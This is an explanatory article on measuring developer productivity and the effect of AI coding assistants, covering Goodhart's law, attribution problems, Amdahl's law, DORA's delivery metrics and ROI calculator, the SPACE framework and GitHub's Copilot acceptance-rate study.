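# Measuring developer productivity gains with DORA, SPACE and telemetry metrics

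## What productivity measures count, and how they can mislead

Developer productivity is the value of software work produced per unit of developer time or cost. Companies want to measure it because software engineers are expensive, and a manager who has just bought an AI coding assistant for a thousand of them wants to know whether it made them faster. But the value of software work is hard to measure. A sales team can report the money it brought in, while a software feature's value may appear months after release and be hard to separate from the work of designers, marketers and everyone else. So companies use proxies, which are quantities that they can observe and that they hope rise and fall with value.

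Companies widely use several kinds of proxy for developer productivity. The DORA metrics, five measures maintained by a Google research group, track how quickly and reliably a team gets changes into production. SPACE, a framework from 2021, combines activity with satisfaction, performance, communication and efficiency. Telemetry, the data that developers' tools record automatically, can be used to count almost anything developers do with those tools. Some companies run controlled trials, and many have recently started tracking how much their engineers use AI. Nearly all of these methods measure something that happens between the idea for a code change and its delivery to users.

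### The path of a code change

Suppose an online shop's checkout page rejects some valid postcodes. Customers complain, and a manager decides the fault is worth fixing. A developer finds the bad rule and rewrites it, perhaps with an AI assistant, saving her edits in batches called commits. She then opens a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues review before it joins the shared code. Automated tests run. A colleague reads the change, asks for a correction and approves it, and the developer merges it. Deployment puts the new version on the shop's servers, and some customers who would have given up now complete their orders.

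| Stage | What the company can record | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and writing | Staff hours, salaries, spending on AI tools | Input |
| Writing and review | Lines of code, commits, pull requests, review comments | Activity |
| Deployment | Working features released, time from commit to release, failed releases | Output |
| Use | Completed orders, complaints, revenue | Outcome |

Productivity metrics do not divide neatly into categories. Many companies treat merged pull requests as output, but the count does not show whether a change was worth making, so it belongs with the activity metrics.

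*Measuring developer productivity*, by the programmer Kent Beck and the engineering writer Gergely Orosz, divides the path from work to business value into effort, output, outcome (customers behave differently) and impact (value flows back to the company). Measures taken early on this path are easy to collect but also easy to distort. Later measures keep everyone working toward the same goal, but nobody can tell who contributed what. For example, the shop can count the developer's commits exactly, but it can only guess her share of revenue in a quarter that also had a holiday sale. Beck and Orosz put the DORA metrics at the late end of the path, which seems generous because a team can deploy ten times a day without changing anything that customers notice.

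### Lines of code

The oldest activity metric is lines of code, and the best-known story against it comes from Apple. In 1982, managers on the Lisa computer project began asking programmers to report how many lines they had written each week. Bill Atkinson, who wrote the machine's graphics library, QuickDraw, had just reworked part of it to run six times faster with 2,000 fewer lines. According to the Computer History Museum's *MacPaint and QuickDraw Source Code*, he entered "-2000" on the form, and a few weeks later the managers stopped asking him to fill it in.

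Deleting code can be progress because someone has to read and test every line, and keep it working when the code around it changes. A shorter program that does the same job also has fewer places where faults can go unnoticed. A line count is worse than imprecise for Atkinson's week because it records his progress as negative output.

Modern telemetry studies still use this kind of measure. *Evolving with AI* (2026) used typed characters as a proxy for productivity and found that the count grew by 587 characters a month among developers who used AI tools, against 75 among those who did not. This is good evidence that the AI users produced more text, but keystroke counts cannot show whether the software improved.

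### Goodhart's law

Lines of code misled Apple's managers even though Atkinson made no attempt to inflate them. Attaching rewards to a count adds another problem, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In an account reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he recalls how central banks in the early 1970s tried to control inflation by steering the money supply. Each country tended to pick the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, seemingly most severely for the measures the banks had picked. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked, in what he meant as a throwaway line, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once policymakers try to use it for control.

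*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the law through a 1996 reformulation by Keith Hoskin to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Her paper on audit in British universities, *'Improving ratings'* (1997), has the wording most people now quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Productivity measures commonly become misleading when people game them. Beck saw this at Facebook, where he helped set up surveys of developer sentiment. The surveys gave useful feedback for a year. Then staff reduced the answers to a single score to follow trends. The score became part of performance reviews and then became a goal. Managers began offering good reviews in exchange for top marks, while directors cut teams that scored badly, whether or not the cuts made sense. The company ended up knowing less about developer sentiment than it had before it introduced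 the score. In *Developer Productivity Metrics*, an interview sponsored by a metrics vendor, Beck adds that, as well as distorting the measure, people degrade the system itself to produce the number.

A metric can also part company with its goal when nobody is gaming it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four mechanisms, and only one of them, the adversarial kind, needs people with aims of their own. The other three translate easily into software work:

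- Any count mixes real output with luck. A company that promotes the ten developers with the highest counts this quarter will promote some lucky ones, and their numbers will sag afterwards. (The paper calls this regressional.)
- A relationship that held in the ordinary range may fail outside it. Pull requests may track value tolerably when each takes a person a day to write, and stop doing so when an assistant drafts ten in an hour. (Extremal.)
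- The company's own intervention may cut the link. Suppose good teams get quick approvals because their changes are clear. A company that automates approval will get the speed without the clarity. (Causal.)

A recent case shows how the unit being counted can change with little sign of gaming. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers and looked for gaming. Splitting work into smaller pieces would have been the obvious way to inflate the count, but the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Over the same rollout, the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Merged pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold. That figure understates the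 growth in lines of code, because the typical pull request became larger, and overstates the growth in human-reviewed pull requests, which by rough multiplication rose about 1.6-fold per developer.

### Attribution

Even a sound productivity measure does not show why productivity changed. Suppose Ana merges 20 pull requests a month and Ben merges 10. Ana, who likes new tools, starts using an AI assistant in March, and Ben does not. In April the company speeds up its automated tests. By May, Ana merges 22 and Ben 11. Both gained 10%, though only Ana used the assistant, so the best guess is that it had no effect. A manager who compares users with non-users will conclude that the assistant doubles output, and one who compares Ana with her earlier self will credit it with the 10% gain.

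The managers need the counterfactual, the number that Ana would have merged in May without the tool, but nobody can observe it. The attribution problem is the difficulty of telling how much of a change the tool caused. The first manager overlooked a selection effect, which means that the people who chose the tool already differed from those who did not.

Such differences can be very large. At the company that He and colleagues studied, early adopters were already almost two standard deviations above other developers in pull requests before they started using AI tools. The researchers therefore compared each developer with their own earlier months, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same (Ben's role in the example above). This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that adopters would otherwise have followed the same trend as those colleagues.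 It fails if eager developers change their working habits in the same month they adopt the tools.

It also cannot separate the effects of changes that reach everyone at once, as the company's target, new AI models and automated reviewers all did. He and colleagues trace a gain of about 1.5-fold to each developer's own adoption and use of AI, though that figure rests partly on an association, since people who ship more code also accumulate more AI use. The rest of the 2.09-fold rise occurred across all developers in the same months and may be partly due to AI. The data can only place AI's effect between 1.5-fold and 2.09-fold, even with 28 months of records, which few companies could match.

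*Intuition to Evidence* (2025), a company study of an assistant named DeputyDev, reports that heavy users were not systematically better performers at the start, and treats this as support for a causal interpretation. The finding rules out prior performance as an explanation, but a developer who happens to get a clear, busy project will probably use the assistant more and ship more, regardless of how much the assistant helps. A randomised trial addresses both problems by assigning the tool at random.

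### The bottleneck calculation

Writing code is only one stage of delivering software, so speeding it up has a limited effect. Suppose a developer spends 12 hours of a 40-hour week (30%) on coding and the other 28 on meetings, review, testing and other tasks. If coding became instant, the same work would still take 28 hours, making the developer 40/28, or about 1.43, times as fast overall.

This is Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who wrote in 1967 about the limits of speeding up computation with many processors. If a share *f* of the work becomes *s* times as fast and nothing else changes, then

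speedup = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

and as *s* grows without limit the result approaches 1/(1 − *f*). With *f* at 30%, doubling the speed of coding yields 1.18 and a tenfold increase yields 1.37, so most of the possible gain arrives early. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which applies the formula to chip design, works a similar case: making a 20% share of the work twenty times as fast speeds up the whole by 1.235, just short of the ceiling of 1.25.

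Estimates of the share of working time developers spend writing code vary widely. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues, 2026), 21 developers at SAP put it at 29% of their week, close to the example above. Developers at Microsoft put it at about 11% in *Time Warp* (2025), which would cap the gain at a factor of 1.12. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites two industry surveys that both put the share at 16%, along with an estimate of more than 60% for a broad definition of coding that includes debugging and refactoring (tidying code without changing what it does). At 60%, the ceiling is a factor of 2.5. Anyone who quotes a ceiling should therefore say what counts as coding, since the definition can matter more than the quality of the assistant.

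The formula also assumes that the time spent on other stages stays the same, but AI can change it. AI tools can debug and test as well, and adding those two activities to writing raises the SAP developers' share to 53% and their ceiling to 2.1. Faster writing can also slow down later stages. At the company with the doubling target, the load on each reviewer doubled, and AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer than comparable ones to get from first human review to merging. Stages also overlap. *Between Spark and Silicon* points out that finishing code sooner doesn't help if the code would have to wait for a fixed review slot anyway. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (2026) suggests that differences in checking effort explain much of the mixed evidence on coding assistants, with gains where checking takes little effort and losses where it takes a lot. The calculation is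 a weak forecast and is best used to guard against inferring that a company is ten times faster because its coding is.

### Adoption and effect

Figures on how fast a tool spreads don't show how much it raises output, though people often use them that way. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company in the doubling study increased its spending on one AI tool, Claude Code, from $42 to $856 per developer per month, roughly twentyfold. Pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. The heaviest users roughly tripled their pull requests while light users gained nothing, but a simple adoption rate counts both groups the same.

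The same gap appears at the national scale. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) uses open-source Python contributions to estimate that adoption in the United States is around 30%. Combined with the study's own cautious estimate of the effect on output, that implies savings of $9.6 billion to $14.4 billion in 2024. Using larger effects from other research raises the figure to $64 billion to $96 billion. Even at the same adoption rate, the estimated value varies by a factor of more than six depending on the assumed effect on output.

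Some companies rank staff on leaderboards by the number of tokens (units of text) their AI tools process. These leaderboards measure adoption, which is also the subject of the argument that AI will spread slowly, as earlier technologies did. Neither establishes the uplift, the factor by which AI increases output.

The difference between measured and actual productivity matters most at companies that build AI, because they aim to automate their own research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) warns that this automation could bring dangerous capabilities sooner and outpace human oversight, and that benchmark scores are an uncertain guide to how much it speeds up research. A lab with poor measures could miss a speedup as it happens, or report one that hasn't occurred.

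## DORA's software delivery metrics and annual survey

The best-known measures of software delivery come from DORA, short for DevOps Research and Assessment. In DevOps, the people who write software share responsibility for running it. DORA grew out of research that Gene Kim, Nicole Forsgren and Jez Humble did in 2013. In his foreword to DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), Kim recalls that releasing software then often involved hundreds of risky manual steps, so companies did it only once a year. The 2013 research suggested that deploying several times a day was practical, and that reliability seemed to require smaller and more frequent deployments. DORA joined Google Cloud in 2018.

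### The five metrics

In *DORA's software delivery performance metrics*, Nathen Harvey, who leads the DORA team, divides the five current metrics into measures of throughput (how many changes reach production) and instability (how often deployments go wrong).

| Metric | Definition | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Change lead time | Time from committing a change to version control to having it deployed in production | Throughput |
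| Deployment frequency | Number of deployments in a given period, or the time between deployments | Throughput |
| Failed deployment recovery time | Time to recover from a deployment that fails and needs immediate intervention | Throughput |
| Change fail rate | Share of deployments that need immediate intervention afterwards, such as a rollback or an urgent fix | Instability |
| Deployment rework rate | Share of deployments that are unplanned and happen because of an incident in production | Instability |

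Change fail rate and rework rate overlap. DORA introduced the rework rate in 2024 because its researchers suspected that the change fail rate was a proxy for the amount of rework a team had to do. In an example from the CD Foundation, an industry group, a team that deploys ten times has a rework rate of 30% if three of those deployments are unplanned. The foundation adds that teams still using the older four metrics may already be capturing most of this rework in their change fail rate. In 2023, DORA had also narrowed recovery time to failures caused by a software change, which excludes events such as a data-centre outage. A company that compares its recovery times across those years should check that it used the same definition throughout.

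Both instability metrics are also ratios, so if AI increases the number of deployments, customers can experience more failures while the metrics stay the same. A team with a 5% fail rate, for example, has five failures in 100 deployments and ten in 200.

### What happens when AI speeds up the writing

Suppose a developer spends 16 hours writing a change and commits it once, when she has finished. Review, testing and release take another 30 hours. If an AI assistant halves the writing time to 8 hours, the total time falls by 17%, from 46 hours to 38. Her change lead time stays at 30 hours because it is measured from the commit.

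This depends on her committing only once. Many developers commit early and often. If a company measures lead time from the first commit, it includes most of the time they spend writing code, so the gain shortens it. Two companies with the same gain can therefore report different results because their developers commit at different points in their work.

Deployment frequency may or may not move. If the developer starts a new change as soon as she commits the last one, she used to finish 2.5 changes in a 40-hour week and now finishes five. As long as the team deploys each change separately and the reviewers keep up, her deployments double. But several ordinary arrangements would prevent that:

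- The team releases every Friday. Each release now carries five of her changes where it used to carry 2.5, but the team still deploys once a week.
- Reviewers can handle only 2.5 of her changes a week. After four weeks, ten changes are waiting, and the next one will wait another four weeks for its turn. Frequency stays the same while lead time grows from 30 hours to more than a month.
- She spends the saved time on design work, or on helping a colleague.

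Customers of a team that releases every Friday get twice as many changes, but neither lead time nor deployment frequency improves. If reviewers are overloaded, customers get no extra changes and lead time gets much worse, which is the kind of problem DORA designed the metrics to expose. If the metrics don't change after a company buys AI assistants, it could mean that the assistants don't help, or that they help with a stage that comes before lead time is measured.

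Harvey says the metrics can assess the delivery of large language models, among other products. But the metrics cover only work that reaches production. If a researcher runs an experiment, learns from it and throws the code away, none of the five metrics changes.

### How the survey works

A company can calculate these metrics from its own deployment records, but DORA's annual report uses a questionnaire, which 4,867 people answered between 13 June and 21 July 2025. DORA recruited most of them through blog posts, emails, social media and word of mouth, then used a survey panel to reach groups and industries that would otherwise have been underrepresented. Respondents came from more than 100 countries, but they are not a random sample of developers, and people who answer a long questionnaire about software delivery probably care about it more than most.

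Respondents estimate their team's performance by choosing from broad bands. Lead time has six, from less than an hour to more than six months. The 30-hour lead time in the example above falls between one day and one week, and it could grow fivefold without changing the answer. It is also somewhat unclear whose performance people are reporting, because DORA intends the metrics for a single application or service, but the printed question on deployment frequency asks how often "your organization" deploys.

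DORA measures AI adoption with three questions about the previous three months: how much respondents relied on AI at work, how much they trusted its output, and how often they turned to it when they had a problem to solve. It combines the answers into one score because people tend to answer all three similarly.

The researchers start by diagramming what they believe causes what. For instance, experience might affect both how much someone uses AI and how effective they are. They check whether the survey answers fit the diagram, and use the diagram to decide which background factors to hold constant. They then estimate how each outcome varies with AI adoption, using a Bayesian model that initially assumes any effect is probably small. They report the results in standard deviations, which measure how spread out the answers are. An estimate of 0.1 for throughput would mean that someone one standard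 deviation above average in AI adoption reports throughput a tenth of a standard deviation higher than an otherwise similar person with average adoption.

DORA can control only for what it asked about, so the respondents it compares may not be "otherwise similar". If well-run teams adopt AI sooner, for example, a selection effect may remain. Another problem is that the adoption score includes trust. A developer whose AI tools work well on her code will trust them more and also feel more effective, so the adoption and effectiveness scores would rise together even if using AI more had no effect on anyone else. Both scores may also be higher for cheerful people because they give higher ratings to everything.

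In 2025, DORA stopped calling its estimates effects and started calling them comparisons, explaining that it did not want to give false assurances about causes. However, the executive summary of the same report still states that AI adoption improves throughput. DORA also describes the survey as a snapshot rather than a video, because it surveys each person once and does not follow teams over time. The survey is good evidence about what developers do and believe. For example, 90% used AI at work, and more than 80% thought it had made them more productive. The links between AI and delivery are better treated as hypotheses that a company can test on its own records, as DORA recommends.

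### From 2024 to 2025

DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2024) estimated that each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5% fall in delivery throughput and a 7.2% fall in stability. This result surprised many people. The analyst firm RedMonk described some of the report's findings as counterintuitive in *DORA Report 2024* (2024), and Kim began calling the AI result "the DORA 2024 anomaly".

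In the 2025 survey, people with higher AI adoption reported higher throughput and more of their time spent on valuable work than similar people with lower adoption, reversing both 2024 results. They also reported better product performance, which had shown no clear relationship with AI adoption in 2024. Instability was still higher. Burnout and friction at work showed no relationship with AI adoption.

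DORA suggests that people, teams and tools had adapted. This is plausible, since the models improved a lot between the two surveys and developers had another year to learn to use them. But different people answered each year and DORA changed how it measured and reported the results, so only the directions of the estimates are comparable. The 2025 gain also seems modest. Harvey told TechTarget that "it's not a huge improvement, but it is decidedly an improvement."

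DORA found no sign that instability did less harm where AI adoption was high. Instability went with worse product performance and more burnout, however much AI people used. DORA was testing some people's argument that higher instability is acceptable in exchange for speed, because a team that ships quickly can also fix its mistakes quickly.

The 2025 report also stopped sorting teams into performance tiers. DORA grouped respondents by eight measures, including throughput, instability, burnout and friction, and found seven typical profiles. They range from "harmonious high-achievers" (20% of respondents), who do well on everything, to teams with "foundational challenges" (10%), who do badly on almost everything. The profiles in between are more useful for showing what delivery metrics can miss. Teams that are "constrained by process" (17%) run stable systems but report high burnout and produce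 little of value, so a manager looking only at their failure rates would think they were fine. "Stable and methodical" teams (15%) make good products but ship slowly, so the old focus on delivery speed would have underrated them.

The two best groups in DORA's profiles, with nearly 40% of respondents, have both speed and stability, so DORA argues that the trade-off between them is a myth. The profiles show that the two can coexist, but not that a given team can speed up without breaking more things. The same survey links AI to both higher throughput and higher instability, which looks very much like a trade-off.

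These findings are already becoming dated. In mid-2025, 61% of respondents had never used AI in agent mode, where it makes changes without direct supervision, so the survey mostly describes chatbots and code completion. Google's Ryan Salva announced the report on 23 September 2025 in *How are developers using AI?*, and DORA appears not to have published a 2026 edition by early December. Some of the numbers that people now attribute to the 2025 report come from Faros AI, a company that sells engineering analytics, rather than DORA.

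### The J-curve and the sample calculator

*The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) is DORA's guide for companies that want to put a financial value on AI tools. DORA wrote it with delta, a Google Cloud consulting team that helps customers adopt AI and therefore has a commercial interest in the guide's conclusions. The guide's main idea is that productivity follows a J-curve when a company adopts AI, first dipping and later climbing above its starting point. DORA says productivity dips because developers need time to learn the tools, they have to check AI-generated code, and testing and approval have to adjust to a larger volume of changes.

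The guide includes a sample calculation for a company with 500 technical staff.

| Item | Assumption | First-year amount |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved | 12.5% of the time of 500 people who cost $176,000 each | +$11,000,000 |
| Extra features | Six more features; a third succeed, each adding 0.5% to revenue of $100 million | +$990,000 |
| Extra downtime | Failures rise from 5% of 50 deployments to 6% of 56; each lasts four hours at $100,000 an hour | −$344,000 |
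| Tools, training and infrastructure | Mostly training, at $9,600 a person | −$5,065,000 |
| J-curve | Productivity falls 15% for three months | −$3,300,000 |
| Net benefit | 39% return on an investment of $8,365,000 | +$3,281,000 |

Before AI, 5% of 50 deployments fail each year, and these 2.5 failures cost $1 million in downtime. Afterwards, 6% of 56 deployments fail, and these 3.36 failures cost $1.344 million. About $120,000 of the increase comes from deploying more often and the other $224,000 from the higher failure rate. According to the guide's appendix, the value of the extra features does not make up for the added instability, but in the table that value is almost three times the added downtime cost.

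The rise from 5% to 6% is an assumption. DORA's survey linked AI adoption to higher instability, but reported the link only in standard deviations, which can't be converted into percentage points of failed deployments without further data. The survey also could not have detected such a small rise directly, because 5% and 6% both fall in its 4% to 8% band. The 5% starting point is optimistic, since about 64% of the 2025 respondents reported a change fail rate above 8%. A company whose rate rose from 10% to 12%, the same proportional increase, would lose $688,000, twice as much.

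None of this changes the total much, because nearly all of the value comes from the first line. DORA assumes that each developer saves a net hour a day, and notes that published estimates range from 40 to 150 minutes. If every other number stays the same, the company breaks even at about 42 minutes, loses 5% of its investment at 40, and gains 236% at 150. The guide also suggests multipliers for cautious and hopeful scenarios. In the sample calculation, its cautious example (value down a fifth, costs up by half) produces a 26% loss, and its hopeful example produces a 109% gain.

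Another weak assumption is the cost of the tools, which DORA puts at $330 per person per year for licences and usage. The company in He and colleagues' study came to spend $856 per developer per month on Claude Code. At that rate, DORA's sample company would lose 13% in its first year, although developers at the real company also increased their output by much more than DORA assumes.

DORA openly calls the calculation a high-uncertainty estimate meant to start a conversation, and encourages companies to enter their own numbers. Used that way, the calculator is helpful because it shows that the whole case depends on how much time people actually save. The risk is that someone will present the 39% without mentioning how uncertain it is.

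### Is the J-curve measured or assumed?

DORA has assumed that the curve applies to AI tools. The guide calls it a "conceptual model" that DORA expects most companies to encounter, and says that its depth and length are unpredictable. The 15% and the three months are inputs that the user can change. DORA says that it has consistently found the same pattern with earlier changes, such as continuous delivery and internal platforms, and that its guidance on generative AI confirms it. But *Impact of Generative AI in Software Development* (2025), an earlier DORA guide, says only that new technology "can lead to some near-term decreases in productivity", which is a weaker claim than a measured curve.

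Measuring a J-curve requires following the same teams from before they adopt AI until well afterwards. The annual survey cannot do this because each person answers it only once. The association between AI adoption and throughput changed from negative in 2024 to positive in 2025, which fits a J-curve, but better models or a different mix of respondents could explain the change just as well.

In the 2025 survey, instability rose with AI adoption even though AI users had a median of 16 months' experience with the tools. This is some evidence against the guide's view that higher instability is a temporary part of early adoption. The users' companies may have adapted more slowly than they did, but 16 months is still much longer than the three months DORA uses in its calculator.

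The calculator does not really model a dip either. It counts an hour saved per developer per day for all twelve months, including the three in which productivity is supposed to be down 15%. The saved hour offsets most of that drop, leaving those months only 2.5% below normal. If the savings started after the dip, the first-year return would fall from 39% to about 6%.

Leaders can use a curve with no fixed depth or length to excuse almost any bad result. If productivity falls after six months, they can say the company is still in the dip, and if it falls further, they can say the dip was deeper than expected. DORA advises leaders to present an early loss as "not a failure of the tool but the calculated reality of the adoption lifecycle". If the loss persists, the guide says that AI amplifies whatever is already there and that poor returns rarely come from the technology itself. If leaders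 accept both explanations, very little could count as evidence against the tool.

The J-curve does reflect a real problem, though. People need time to learn, and a company that cancels every new tool after one bad month will never benefit from any of them. The amplifier idea can also be partly tested, since the data could contradict it. For example, DORA found that AI adoption was associated with better team performance where teams focused on their users, and could be associated with worse performance where they did not.

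The sensible way to use the J-curve is for the company to write down, before the rollout, how far it expects productivity to fall, when it expects it to recover, and what it will do if it does not. A company that had accepted DORA's sample figures would start questioning the rollout in the fourth month if productivity had not recovered.

### Using the metrics as targets

Harvey warns companies not to turn the metrics into goals. His example is an order that every application must deploy several times a day by the end of the year, which makes teams more likely to game the numbers, as Goodhart's law predicts. He also advises against making teams compete and against comparing very different applications, such as a mobile app and a mainframe system. He would rather a team follow one application over time, using several metrics with some tension between them.

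DORA's calculator is in tension with this advice. Users enter a "target" number of deployments and a "target" change fail rate, and the calculator converts both into dollars for the finance department. DORA intends these targets as forecasts. But if an executive approves a budget based on a promised 56 deployments a year, the engineers will probably be criticized if they make only 50.

Using several metrics also protects less against gaming than it seems to. Suppose a team makes 50 deployments a month, five of which fail, and then adds 50 trivial ones, such as spelling corrections on help pages. Its deployment frequency doubles, its fail rate drops from 10% to 5% and its rework rate halves. Its average lead time probably falls too, since trivial changes get through review quickly. Four of the five metrics have improved, but customers have gained almost nothing. This would be hard to detect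 because Harvey recommends breaking work into smaller changes as a common way to improve all five.

Viktor Farcic, who co-hosts the podcast DevOps Paradox, goes further in *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), arguing that every technical metric a company has is already gamed. That seems too strong, because a team that looks at its own lead time once a month to decide what to fix has no reason to cheat. His objection is much more convincing for company-wide dashboards, particularly if they affect bonuses or headcount.

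The technology consultancy Thoughtworks takes the opposite view. In *DORA metrics* (2026), it gives the metrics its top rating, "Adopt", and calls them "more important than ever" now that AI writes so much code. Thoughtworks argues that faster code generation is not producing better outcomes if lead times don't fall and deployments don't become more frequent. The team that releases every Friday is a counterexample, since it delivers twice as many changes while its lead time and deployment frequency stay the same. Thoughtworks's argument about instability is stronger. A rising rework rate is an early sign that a team is shipping AI-written code it has not properly checked, and a company that only counted how much code its developers produced would miss it. Like Harvey, Thoughtworks recommends that teams discuss the numbers in their regular meetings rather than build elaborate dashboards.

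## The SPACE framework and developer surveys

The DORA metrics mostly cover the stretch from committing code to releasing it. Nicole Forsgren, one of the researchers who created them, called this a limitation in a 2023 interview with Gergely Orosz. Developers also design features, review code and help colleagues. In 2021 Forsgren, the computer scientist Margaret-Anne Storey and four colleagues at Microsoft published SPACE, a framework meant to cover all of this work.

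### Five dimensions and three levels

Forsgren and her co-authors began with five beliefs they considered myths: that productivity is all about activity, that it is only about individuals, that one metric can capture it, that only managers benefit from measuring it, and that it depends only on tools and systems. Their case against the first myth is the most useful for judging AI tools. Commits may rise because the tools improved or because developers are working late to make up for bad ones, and the count doesn't show which. When companies moved to home working in the pandemic, some activity measures rose while some developers were close to burning out.

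The name SPACE comes from the five dimensions in the table. The metrics and numbers describe an imaginary team that has just adopted an AI coding assistant.

| Dimension | What it covers | Metric chosen | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction and well-being | How fulfilled and healthy developers are | Average agreement with "I am happy with my tools", from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
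| Performance | The outcome of the work | Faults that customers report in a month | 12 | 12 |
| Activity | Counts of actions or outputs | Pull requests merged per developer in a month | 10 | 14 |
| Communication and collaboration | How people work together | Average rating of review comments, from 1 to 5 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Efficiency and flow | Progress with few delays or interruptions | Hours a pull request waits for review | 10 | 18 |

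A company can measure each dimension for an individual, a team or the whole system that carries work from idea to customer. The same metric can look good at one level and bad at another. For example, a developer may finish every review within an hour of getting it, while her team's review times look slow because team policy keeps all pull requests open for a day so that everyone can see them.

As a rule of thumb, a company using SPACE should choose metrics from at least three of its dimensions, and at least one metric should capture developers' own perceptions, usually through a survey. A company that already counts commits gains little by adding pull requests and coding time, since all three fall under the activity dimension.

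A set of metrics can satisfy these rules and still improve when code review gets worse. Among the framework's own examples, the number of reviews completed belongs to activity, the speed of reviews to performance, and the time it takes to merge a pull request to collaboration. If reviewers start approving changes without reading them, all three improve. Developers may even report that they are happier with their reviewing load, which adds a fourth dimension and a measure of perception. To guard against this, a company has to include a metric that gets worse when reviewing does, such as the number of faults that reach customers.

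### A rollout without a verdict

The developers in the table are happier and merge 40% more pull requests, but each pull request waits 80% longer for review. SPACE doesn't specify how to weigh these changes against each other, so it can't determine whether the assistant made the team more productive.

Averaging the percentage changes across the dimensions with equal weights can show either a gain or a loss from the same data, depending on whether a metric is recorded as a time or a speed. Satisfaction rose 20%, activity rose 40%, two metrics stayed the same and the review wait got 80% worse, growing from 10 hours to 18. The average change is −4%, but it becomes +3% if the longer wait is recorded as a 44% fall in review speed.

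Forsgren and her co-authors deliberately left out a total score. They argued that productivity depends too much on context for one number to rank teams across a company or an industry, and that staff will infer what a company values from any number it picks. A team rated only on the tasks it completes will neglect work that helps other people, such as training new colleagues. They wanted metrics that could conflict, so that a gain in one at the expense of another would be visible.

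A manager still has to renew the assistant's licence or cancel it. If she renews, she has decided that the extra pull requests are worth the longer wait, so she has used weights even if she never wrote them down. But she only needs to make the trade-off explicit for this one decision. She could, for instance, renew for three months on condition that the review wait falls back below 12 hours. SPACE helps her decide because it shows that reviewers have become the bottleneck, which a count of pull requests would have hidden.

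### The Copilot study

GitHub, the Microsoft-owned code-hosting company, used SPACE in an early attempt to link an AI assistant's logs to productivity. For *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) emailed 17,420 users of the free preview of GitHub Copilot, which then suggested code as they typed. They matched 2,047 responses to four weeks of usage logs. Respondents rated 12 statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot", and the researchers averaged the ratings into one score. The statements covered every SPACE dimension except activity, which can be measured better from logs than from memory.

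Over the four weeks, the average respondent saw 1,872 suggestions and accepted 504, of which 241 were still unchanged ten minutes later. The best predictor of how productive people felt was the acceptance rate, the share of displayed suggestions that the developer accepts. The share of accepted suggestions that remained unchanged after ten minutes had no correlation with how productive people felt. The researchers had expected it to matter, since a developer who accepts a suggestion and then deletes it has wasted time on both. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that a suggestion can be a useful starting point even if the developer then rewrites it.

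All the measures correlated weakly with the survey score. Acceptance rate had the highest correlation, 0.24, which means it accounts for about 6% of the variation in people's answers. Several similar measures reached 0.22 or 0.23.

Acceptance rate is also easy to inflate. Ziegler and colleagues point out that the vendor could cut every suggestion in half and offer the second half once the user had accepted the first. Suppose a developer sees 100 suggestions and accepts 27. After the change, she accepts 54 halves and rejects the first halves of the other 73, so her acceptance rate rises from 27% to 43% even though she ends up with the same code. All eight researchers worked at GitHub, which had a product to sell, but they published their data and advised against using acceptance rate as the only test of quality.

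### Checking logs against feelings

The Copilot study found that the logged acceptance rate loosely tracks how productive developers feel. *Sea Change in Software Development* (2023) goes further and treats the rate as a measure of productivity itself, presenting its rise as evidence that Copilot has a large effect on productivity. In support, it cites surveys that link acceptance to how productive developers say they are.

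That reasoning is circular. Acceptance rate was chosen as a metric because it agreed with the surveys, so it can't independently confirm them. If developers overestimate how much the assistant helps, both measures will overstate the benefit.

The argument would still fail even if felt productivity had a correlation of 0.5 with actual productivity. Given the correlation of 0.24 between acceptance and felt productivity, the correlation between acceptance and actual productivity could be anything from −0.72 to 0.96.

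To avoid this circularity, a company needs a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as task completion times with and without the tool. Ziegler and colleagues cite a 25-person trial in which Copilot had no measurable effect on completion times, even though participants liked it. A trial that small could easily miss a real gain, but METR's later trials with open-source developers also found a gap between perceived and measured speed.

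### DevEx and the case for surveys

In 2023 Forsgren and Storey, with Abi Noda and Michaela Greiler, published a narrower successor to SPACE called DevEx, short for developer experience. It focuses on feedback loops (how quickly developers get answers from tests, tools and colleagues), cognitive load (how much they have to keep in mind to do a task) and flow state (whether they can work without interruption).

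Storey told Orosz that many companies had found SPACE too broad to apply, and that she often saw them fall back on counting pull requests, which she and her colleagues advise against. Atlassian, which sells tools to software development teams, reports signs of the same problem in *The State of Developer Experience in 2025* (2025). It found that SPACE is the most widely used measure of productivity, used by more than half of developers, but that the amount of code written or changed ranks third and hours worked fifth.

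"DevEx: What Actually Drives Productivity" recommends starting with surveys. Forsgren, a coauthor, says they are faster, since a company usually takes one to three years to clean and validate the data from its own systems. Logs can also show how long a review took, but not whether the wait held anyone up. Forsgren said that when surveys and logs disagree, she has found the survey to be right more often than not.

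She offered no data for that, and it probably depends on the question. Developers' own answers are better evidence than any log of whether slow reviews frustrate them, but they can only estimate how long last week's work would have taken without an AI assistant, because they didn't do it that way.

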